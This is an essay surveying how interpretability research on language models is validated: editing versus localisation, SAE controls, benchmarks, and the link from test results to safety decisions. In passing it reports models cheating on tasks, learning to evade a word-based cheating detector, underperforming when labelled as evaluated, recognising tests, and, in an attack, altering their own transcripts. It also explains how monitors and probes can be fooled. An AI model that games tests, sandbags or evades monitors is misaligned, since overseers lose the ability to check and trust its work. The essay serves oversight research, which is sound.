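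With these precautions, a detector that read activations while the agent was writing was the most accurate of those that did not need another language model to read the transcript. The researchers also used detectors to penalise cheating during training, which rewards a model for escaping detection. The model learned to evade a detector based on the words it used, but the activation detector kept working and led to the least cheating. This is a stronger argument for white-box access than a high score on a fixed set of examples.

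Detecting cheating with a probe is still mainly a test of classification. The labels are available, supervised learning works, and a developer could use the probe while being wrong about why the model cheats. A test of understanding would require an investigator to predict which change to a task would stop the cheating, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with shutdown resistance.

Records of cheating could also help researchers label lies. Google DeepMind suggests asking a model about tests it has faked and trying to detect whether it lies. The record would show what the model did, so researchers would not have to rely only on its words. They would still need to check that the model remembered faking the tests and understood that the user did not want this. Otherwise, a false answer could be an honest mistake.

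## Does success on a task show that a model has been understood?

Suppose a researcher believes that a language model represents what is true in 16 of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. She edits those heads, and the model's answers become more truthful. Her result might seem to support three different claims:

1. Editing the 16 heads makes the model more truthful.
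2. The model represents truthfulness in those heads.
3. The edit works because the model represents truthfulness there.

A truthfulness test shows only whether the edit works. A clumsy edit could fail even if the model represents truthfulness in those heads. The edit might also work for some other reason, in which case changing 16 other heads could work just as well. Something similar seems to have happened with GLM-5, where steering vectors made from irrelevant prompts changed the model's behaviour as much as vectors meant to represent test awareness.

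### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing the model there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on facts such as the location of a landmark. They located the facts by causal tracing, an existing method. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. With random noise added to the vectors for the landmark's name, the probability drops to 0.001. The researcher runs the noisy prompt again, but copies in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers:

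tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy prompt, some activations restored) − P(Seattle | noisy prompt)

A large effect means that those layers carry information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that edits the weights in a single layer. ROME's developers had chosen to edit an early layer because tracing effects were largest there on average. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to each fact should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effects are largest. But at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

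These percentages make the result look more extreme than it is. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

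They think tracing does show where a model carries a fact, but that where best to intervene is a different question. A model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. An explanation can therefore be true and still not help with a task that seems to depend on it. *Pando* has a milder example, in which investigators got much better at naming the facts behind a decision but only slightly better at predicting it.

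Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the opposite inference, from a successful edit to a claim about location. Following earlier work, they trained a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction at those heads improved the answers much more than adding one at 16 random heads. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the selected heads were special.

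But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The edit used the same activations as the probe, so a head with an inaccurate probe probably got a poor edit too. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as training without restricting which heads were edited, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had an accurate probe.

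This shows that a small trained edit can change the behaviour from many places, so its success at any one of them is weak evidence about that place. It also shows that a random control can be misleading if the edit suits only the place the researcher already favours. The selected heads may still have something to do with truth, and they did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

### When knowing the mechanism helped

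Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied to Hase and colleagues that some ways of locating facts are more useful than others. Causal tracing identifies components that affect the final answer, but some of these may only extract a fact the model has already looked up. Editing them could change the answer to one question but leave the fact available for others. Guo and colleagues instead tried to find the layers that look up the fact. In one experiment, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, then edited the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

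Researchers edited three models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. If an edit changed the fact at its source, the false answer should appear even when the question has a new format. On multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the false answer over 40 per cent more often than the other approaches. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the rest. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

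However, it mattered little which layers the researchers edited when they changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, or did the same for another sport. The 20 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. A model that guessed among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a lower figure may partly reflect the false answers the edited model had learned.

The experiment is still better evidence of understanding than a successful edit alone. The account of the lookup layers predicted what would happen with new question formats and after retraining, neither of which Guo and colleagues had used to train the edits. They also compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen components of the same total size. Their probe results add less because they used probes to choose the layers.

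### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more drastic test of whether scores reflect understanding. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model read passages that activated each SAE feature and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

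In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the method was not simply giving high scores to everything.

A random network can give the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE may learn a feature for "Tuesday". The description "responds to the word Tuesday" will then correctly explain when the feature is active, but not anything the network learned in training.

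Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature active only on "Tuesday" has a token entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but it didn't rise in the random networks. But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the features learned from noise also had high entropy.

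The overlap also doesn't occur everywhere. Trained networks had a clearer advantage among the smaller Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average description score as evidence that an SAE has found learned computation. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

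In a follow-up, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. The mildest of their three controls kept the SAE's directions near their random starting values. A stricter control froze the directions completely, and another froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions fixed at random | Input weights fixed at random |
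|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Detecting a concept with one feature hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from partly random ones, because an SAE with more than 70,000 features will probably have one that matches a given concept by chance. The editing test distinguishes them better. It replaces the features for Paris with those for Tokyo, then checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how well the partly random SAEs did, and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. But the trained SAEs beat the two stricter controls by 0.09 or more on the editing test, which suggests the test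 measures something the SAEs learned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Anyone who tests enough regions without correcting for the number of tests will find some that appear to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false discoveries and the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well.

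Suppose a network computes the same sum in two places, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. One researcher switches off B, finds that the answer doesn't change, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes that B is. More data from either experiment would not settle the disagreement. It would help more to copy activations from a different sum into A only, so that A and B hold different results, and then check the network's output.

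Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. An explanation that passes a test may therefore be one of many that would pass.

### Tests that aim at the mechanism

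One way around this problem is to test methods on a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. InterpBench uses partly artificial transformers in which researchers have planted an algorithm, and checks whether a method can find the components that carry it out. MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, tests whether methods can locate circuits and the variables a model uses in controlled tasks such as arithmetic.

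Researchers who train a network in the ordinary way can't be sure which algorithm it learned. They can force it to use a particular algorithm instead, but the result may not resemble an ordinary network. A method might do well on planted circuits because they are unusually tidy, so, as with *Pando*, poor results are more informative than good ones.

Another option is to ask for predictions, which are possible even when nobody knows the mechanism. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* does this with olympiad mathematics problems. Each case consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a kind of change, such as renaming the variables or adding irrelevant information. Entrants must predict whether the model will get most of the altered versions wrong. One problem is to find the length of a segment inside a triangle from the lengths of the triangle's three sides. The organisers wrote the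 solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically.

Strong models do fail on such changes. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent when the organisers rephrased it. On another, Qwen3.5's fell from 60 to 20 per cent when they renamed the variables. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often models fail this way.

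A correct forecast would be useful to anyone choosing between two models with the same benchmark score, but it can be made without understanding how the models work. The organisers tested two simple entries, neither of which explains how the model solves the problem, on a small sample where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. A probe on the activations was right about 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right about 69 per cent.

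There may be easier shortcuts. The rules allow black-box statistics and up to an hour of computing per problem, and do not seem to stop an entry from rewording a problem and checking whether the model changes its answer. That would be a sensible way to choose a model, but the competition would then measure skill at behavioural testing. Every type of model in the hidden test also appears in the public validation data, so an entry could learn that one model is usually fragile and always predict that it will fail. The organisers plan to report results separately for each model, which would help expose this, but keeping some models out of the public data would be a stronger safeguard.

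| Test | What earns a high score | Shortcut that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr and InterpBench networks | Finding the components that run a known algorithm | Suiting the method to the way researchers planted the algorithm |
| MIB | Locating circuits and variables in controlled tasks | Picking a component that can control the answer but normally doesn't |
| Forecasting the effect of one change | Stating the result before the experiment | Extrapolating from the model's past behaviour |
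| *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* | Telling whether a right answer would survive changes to the problem | Measuring uncertainty, or trying out reworded problems |

Forecasts are most convincing when the explanation implies something that past behaviour doesn't. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If the claim is true, removing that direction will make the model answer requests it has always refused, which nobody could have predicted from its record of refusals.

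### Should tasks guide the research?

Google DeepMind's team doubts that researchers will come close to fully reverse-engineering large models soon, and does not think they need to. It suspects that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Its successes have come from studying the clear structure. On this view, a partial explanation is useful if it makes a correct prediction.

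The team expects a new method to beat simpler ones, but an explanation only has to make correct, nontrivial predictions, provided that what it explains matters for safety. This distinction addresses a common complaint about proxy tasks. If prompting stops an unwanted behaviour more easily than steering, that is a reason to use prompting, but it doesn't show that the explanation behind the steering is false.

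One example shows what the team means by "non-trivial". Researchers studying made-up answers found SAE features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. The team admits that many steering vectors could interfere with a model saying "I don't know", but it finds this result more convincing because the researchers had searched for the features without looking at whether the model declined to answer.

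*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published later the same week in December 2025, defends the goal of fuller understanding. Potts (2025) had already made a case for deep theory that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He compares AI researchers who see no need for theories to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. He argues that theories of how things work eventually lead to new techniques, and gives the example of induction heads, a mechanism found inside transformers that later helped researchers design other kinds of network.

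But Potts also wants more concrete successes, and when he wrote his essay he could not point to one in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, its developers detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it with further training and new instructions. As far as outsiders know, they did not identify a circuit. Anthropic's later work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a plausible first success, but it was partial and used steering without much understanding of the model.

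Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did that work, and Google DeepMind's essay contrasts his approach with DeepMind's own. His team starts with an interesting question, experiments freely until it has an answer, and uses an objective task mainly as a check at the end. In one project, the researchers began by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two without a clear goal, they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They asked only afterward whether holding it at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak. They might never have found the direction if they had started by looking for a task.

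Google DeepMind's team thinks this works for Lindsey because his group has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. The team advises most researchers to explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that could confirm their findings. It concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team's own members disagree about how much undirected research to do.

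A commenter on the essay thought that this kind of planning would discourage important discoveries. Even after working out mechanics, Newton could not have predicted its uses, and a rule that research must prove useful within ten years would have excluded his work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both could be right, since rare breakthroughs can matter a great deal even if most progress is gradual. But nobody remembers the projects that led nowhere, so Newton's example does not help anyone decide which unfinished projects to continue.

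In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries more about what happens to the projects that survive. He describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen metric, and expects researchers to favor the metric because it is easier to read. They would then do the extra work of using a model's internals, lose to black-box methods, and have no time to learn anything. His example is the natural-language autoencoder, which he thinks may fail on both scoreboards because it can describe thoughts that the activations do not contain. He is too pessimistic about its usefulness, since it helped agents find a hidden motive. His case on understanding is stronger, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

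The two sides disagree mostly about when to test, since Lindsey's team and Google DeepMind's both want an objective check before they believe a result. An ambitious project can make small predictions long before it has a practical use, so a distant goal is no reason not to make them. Researchers who pick a task first have to be equally careful, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, even a benchmark of practical usefulness can produce false discoveries without a suitable control.

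### Checks that could expose a wrong explanation

Scrambling the explanation is one of the easiest controls to run. In SHIFT, for example, reviewers decided which features to remove by looking at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted. A researcher could shuffle this evidence among the features and ask new reviewers to choose. If the classifier improved just as much, the reviewers' understanding of the features could not have been the reason. Farrell and colleagues used random features as a similar control in unlearning.

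Randomising the network is useful when a method produces descriptions or classifications. What to randomise depends on the claim. Keeping the word vectors and randomising everything else tests whether a finding was already present in the words. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on that block, and a partly trained copy can show when in training it appeared. If the real network beats all of B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is

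p = 1 / (B + 1)

so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Full randomisation is no use for testing whether steering makes a model more honest, because a random network writes nonsense with or without steering. A scrambled explanation is a better control there.

To test a claim about location, researchers should try equally good edits elsewhere in the model. In Wang and Veitch's study, editing random heads seemed useless until they made an edit specifically for those heads. Researchers should also edit the same number of weights in each place, as Guo and colleagues did in most of their comparisons.

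The researcher should write down her prediction before running the experiment, and it should concern something she did not use to build the method. For an edited fact, this could be a new question format or the effect of retraining on other facts. She should also predict what will stay the same, which Hase and colleagues measured by checking neighbouring facts. If an edit makes the model place Paris outside France, the model should still place Marseille in France. If it doesn't, the edit had effects the researcher did not understand.

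## From a task result to a safety use

An explanation can pass all these checks and still concern the wrong model. A developer deciding whether to release its next system needs evidence about that system, but the checks apply to the models in the test. The inference from one to the other has four steps:

1. The score measures the ability it is supposed to measure.
2. The ability extends to behaviours that were not in the test.
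3. It extends to more capable models.
4. It adds something to the methods the developer already uses.

### One tool, step by step

A hypothetical company builds a tool that reads a model's activations and reports whether the model has a hidden aim. Its researchers test the tool on 80 small models, 40 of which they trained to have a hidden aim. The tool flags 24 of those 40 (60 per cent) and 2 of the 40 harmless ones (5 per cent). The company then runs the tool on its next large model, gets no warning, and wants to conclude that the model probably has no hidden aim.

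If the harmless models are plain copies of the original, the tool's score could come entirely from detecting the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, rather than the models' aims. The company can check this fairly easily by fine-tuning the harmless models on equally narrow but innocent data and seeing whether false alarms rise.

A tool that passes may still not work on other aims, since one team thought of all 40 and planted them by one procedure. In AuditBench, changing the planting procedure was enough to make the best tool go from nearly always succeeding to usually failing. The company can withhold some kinds of aim and some ways of planting them while it builds the tool, then test on those, but it can't test on aims that nobody has thought of.

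At this point, a tool that works for unknown reasons becomes a problem. In a short online post, Boxo discusses deception probes, which appeal to researchers because they can be trained on a few examples without anyone understanding the model's intentions or reasoning. Boxo argues that such tools only defer the work of understanding "from application to validation". This seems right unless the new situation provides labelled cases, in which case the company can simply measure how well the tool works there.

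The evidence is weakest for more capable models. The company can try the tool on models of several sizes and look for a trend, but the trend may not continue. It could also develop the tool on last year's models, freeze it, and score it on this year's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

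The last step is easy to confuse with beating a baseline. Say the company already questions its models and reads their written reasoning, and this catches 30 of the 40 hidden aims. If the tool's 24 successes are all among those 30, it adds nothing. If they include the 10 that the other methods miss, the tool and those methods together catch all 40. Either way, the tool catches 60 per cent of the aims, fewer than the existing methods do. Researchers therefore need to report which aims each method caught as well as how many. Google DeepMind considers evidence that is uncorrelated with other evidence one of the main things interpretability can offer.

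Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much the missing steps matter. If the company thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a hidden aim before it ran the tool, and the test results carry over exactly, then

P(hidden aim | no warning) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

The lack of a warning has more than halved the risk. But if the tool would detect only 10 per cent of hidden aims in the new model, the risk falls only to 9.5 per cent. The company can't tell from its experiments which figure is closer to the truth. The starting 10 per cent should already reflect what the other methods found, so the relevant detection rate is the one for aims those methods miss.

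A safety argument doesn't have to depend on a single tool. Anthropic gives four kinds of support for its claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of the training it used, and its assessment of the finished models. Several arguments are better than one, but they can share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises tests could distort the assessment, and earlier models that recognised tests could have distorted Anthropic's experience.

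### Existing behaviour or constructed models

Researchers disagree about which test subjects make the third step easier. Google DeepMind's team prefers what it calls robustly useful settings, which resemble important aspects of future systems and look worth studying from several points of view, not just under one theory of how AI might go wrong. The team excludes constructed model organisms because researchers can easily end up studying a quirk of how one was built. Results from the censored Chinese models support this concern. Writing the user's next message made them less honest, even though it was the best way to extract planted secrets from constructed models.

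A commenter on the team's essay agreed that researchers should use practical tasks but thought constructed models would usually be better stand-ins for future systems than present models are. Future systems will probably be expensive to evaluate and aware of their situation, and they may be scheming against the people testing them. Present models mostly lack this combination, so a method may succeed on them for reasons that won't apply to future systems.

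The commenter's example was prefilling, which works well now, perhaps because current models don't check for it, but should work less well on more coherent models. Researchers could test this today by telling a model organism about prefilling attacks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. This might reverse the current ranking of prefilling and white-box tools. The commenter thought the test would also be more informative about future models than another experiment on an ordinary model organism.

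One of the essay's authors replied that some of these conditions don't require a constructed model, because current models already show awareness of their situation and researchers can easily simulate a model that is expensive to evaluate. Simulating a scheming model with prompts is more doubtful. The author was happy with an organism designed to test one specific thing, but doubted that exploring it freely would reveal anything that generalises. The commenter largely accepted this, but still thought that people who develop methods should spend more time on organisms.

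It therefore seems fairly sensible for researchers to look for new phenomena in real models and use constructed ones to vary a single condition. The prefilling experiment isolates one condition well as long as the organism learns only that the attack exists. If its developers also train it to resist the attack, they have settled the comparison in advance, and the experiment can show only whether the white-box tool still works. Real behaviour is still preferable when it has a good enough answer key. The same author preferred real models wherever they provide a good stand-in, and gave test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

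### Imitating a weaker overseer

A task can also imitate future conditions by handicapping the investigator. People can still judge much of what present models write, so an investigator who reads the output has an advantage that may disappear. Google DeepMind proposes removing this advantage by letting only a weaker model, standing in for human overseers, read the output.

The experiment needs three measurements. The weak overseer first judges the outputs alone, then with the help of the white-box tool. A strong overseer, or a record of what the model did, supplies the right answers. The benefit of the tool is

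share of gap closed = (weak with tool − weak alone) / (strong − weak alone)

Suppose the weak overseer is right 60 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the tool, and the strong overseer is right 90 per cent of the time. The tool has then closed half the gap between the two overseers. Any second opinion could produce the same 15-point gain, so the weak overseer should also try a black-box aid, such as another weak model's view.

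A tool can leak information that the test is meant to withhold. A natural-language autoencoder often describes the text the model is processing, so an investigator who isn't allowed to read a program could learn a good deal about it from the descriptions. This is acceptable if the tool would also work on a program no human could follow, but its description of such a program might be just as hard to follow. Withholding the training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in the auditing game, has a similar weakness if the tool contains a copy of the model that has memorized the data.

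These restrictions limit the tester but don't change the model. They can simulate cases where nobody can judge the outputs or produce the relevant situation, but not cases where the model has learned to expect an investigation. Researchers need a different model to test those cases, and they may not have one yet.

### When waiting is better

Google DeepMind advises putting off the study of deception in models that reason in vectors. Waiting also makes sense for other properties that no current model has, if researchers could build a model with the property only by guessing the details they want to learn about. Their results would then depend mostly on the guess. Researchers also lose less by waiting if the experiments will be quick once a suitable model exists.

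Waiting is riskier if a dangerous model might follow soon after the first good test subject, because researchers would then want the tools, control experiments and recorded cases ready. The team thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to today's language models, and that trying hard to understand the current frontier is a robust strategy even if they don't. For people who expect a very different kind of AI, the team suggests studying questions that have stayed relevant across several kinds of network, such as how networks represent more features than they have neurons.

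The wait may be partly over, because researchers can now test white-box monitors on real reasoning that never appears in the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These models still reason partly in words, so they are imperfect stand-ins for models that don't reason in words at all.

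### When a task stops tracking its purpose

A good task can become a bad one as people tune their methods to its quirks. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly look for ways their own tasks could mislead them. One reader objected that the team's essay doesn't explain how to notice when a task has stopped serving its purpose. The objection is fair, though held-out tests are part of the answer.

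Some of the problem is luck. If the imaginary company tried 20 equally good versions of its tool, each with a true detection rate of 60 per cent, the best would score about 74 per cent on 40 models by chance, assuming that the versions make independent errors. Retesting that version on another 40 models of the same kind would reveal this. Finding out whether the tool had adapted to something all such models have in common would require tests that differ in other ways.

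| Held-out test | What a large drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| New models from the same procedure | The best version won partly by luck |
| Different kinds of hidden behaviour | The tool suits the behaviours in the public set |
| Models from another team with its own procedure | The tool detects traces of how researchers planted the behaviour |
| A newer, more capable base model | The ability does not carry over to stronger models |
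| Behaviour that arose in ordinary training | The tool depends on someone having planted the behaviour |

A drop can also mean that the new test is harder, so evaluators should run the other methods on it too. Following successive versions of a tool is also useful. If four versions score 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent on the public task but 50, 58, 59 and 58 on a held-out one, the public task stopped being a good guide after the second version, even though the tool never got much worse. The held-out task will eventually stop being a good guide too if developers see the scores and adjust, so someone other than the developers should keep it and replace it from time to time.

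Models can adapt to tests as well. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of research from 2026, summarises a finding that models score as safer on benchmarks after training on data that describes how evaluations are designed. Publishing a benchmark could therefore make it less valid for later models, even if no developer intends to train on it. The digest also mentions research in which replaying real conversations measured misbehaviour more accurately. Replays are a good held-out test because they start from what users actually asked, but they will seldom include an opportunity for serious harm.

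### Judging research by the decisions it enables

In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a criterion that goes beyond any one benchmark. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. For example, researchers training robots estimated which demonstrations were harming performance, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data.

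Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a researcher specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that proposes a very specific way to choose training data without testing it would rate high on concreteness and low on validation. Orgad and colleagues also value early work that isn't immediately useful. Their example is a study that described some of a network's layers as a kind of memory, which recommended no specific action but influenced later methods for editing facts.

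They blame the lack of practical results partly on incentives, since reviewers can accept a paper for a new method alone but dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. There are also practical obstacles, as many studies examine only how a model predicts a single next token, and most methods need access to weights that the companies with the most capable models keep private.

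The requirement that people would not otherwise have made the decision is close to the fourth step of the inference. An audit is not actionable by this definition if the company would have released the model anyway. But a false explanation can also change a decision, for example by persuading a company to delay a release, so concreteness is worth little without validation. Validation is hardest for the decisions that matter most, because a company that holds back a model may never find out whether it was dangerous.

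Orgad and colleagues also make the stronger claim that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model optimises for. Even if that is true, it is only a reason to try interpretability. It doesn't follow that interpretability can establish alignment, and we would still need tests to show that it can.

### Anthropic's new priorities and the tests they need

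In December 2026 Lindsey announced a substantial shift in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include a concern that monitoring models through their outputs and written reasoning will become less effective, and a growing need to investigate real misbehaviour and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

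A monitor for rare misbehaviour has to be tested at the scale at which it will be used. Goodfire notes that one of Anthropic's investigations covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 481,000 of them. If one transcript in a million contained a serious incident and the monitor caught 90 per cent of those, only about one warning in 1,100 would be correct. A monitor can have an AUC near 1 and still produce mostly false warnings. It could still be useful as a first filter, but its developers should report how many warnings people or other models would have to review.

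How accurate the monitor must be depends on what its users will do with the warnings. Goodfire suggests pausing an agent that is cheating, or finding training tasks that encourage cheating and repairing them. To pause an agent, the monitor must judge a single attempt correctly while there is still time to act. Finding a faulty task is easier because warnings can be counted across many attempts. A probe that catches 60 per cent of cheating and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest attempts would raise about 5 alarms in 100 honest attempts at a sound task, but about 32 in 100 attempts at a task where half involve cheating. The probe may therefore be good enough to identify the faulty task even if it is too unreliable to stop an agent.

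Investigations need a different kind of test. According to Lindsey, they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of its situation drove the decision. Goodfire recounts that the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts, so written records may not be enough. A test could therefore use a practice case with a known cause and an incomplete transcript, and compare investigators who have white-box tools with those who can only read what remains and rerun the model.

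Rerunning the model is a strong baseline when investigators can recreate the situation. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, suggests turning questions about a model into short programs that anyone can run. His program to test for deliberate underperformance gives a model the same tasks with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL", has another model grade the answers from 0 to 10, and checks whether the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average. He proposes training an assistant on many such programs. Their output is reliable training data because it shows what happened when each program ran.

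The program's output is reliable, but it may not measure what we want to know. A model that recognises the tasks as a test even without the label would underperform both times and show no gap. A white-box method could help by detecting signs of suspicion in the unlabelled runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders in this way when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

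Predicting the effects of training is an unusually clean test because the answer doesn't exist until the model is trained. Researchers could study the model and the planned training data, record which unwanted behaviours they expect, and then train the model. Their forecasts should beat those of people who have read the same data and trained a smaller model on it.
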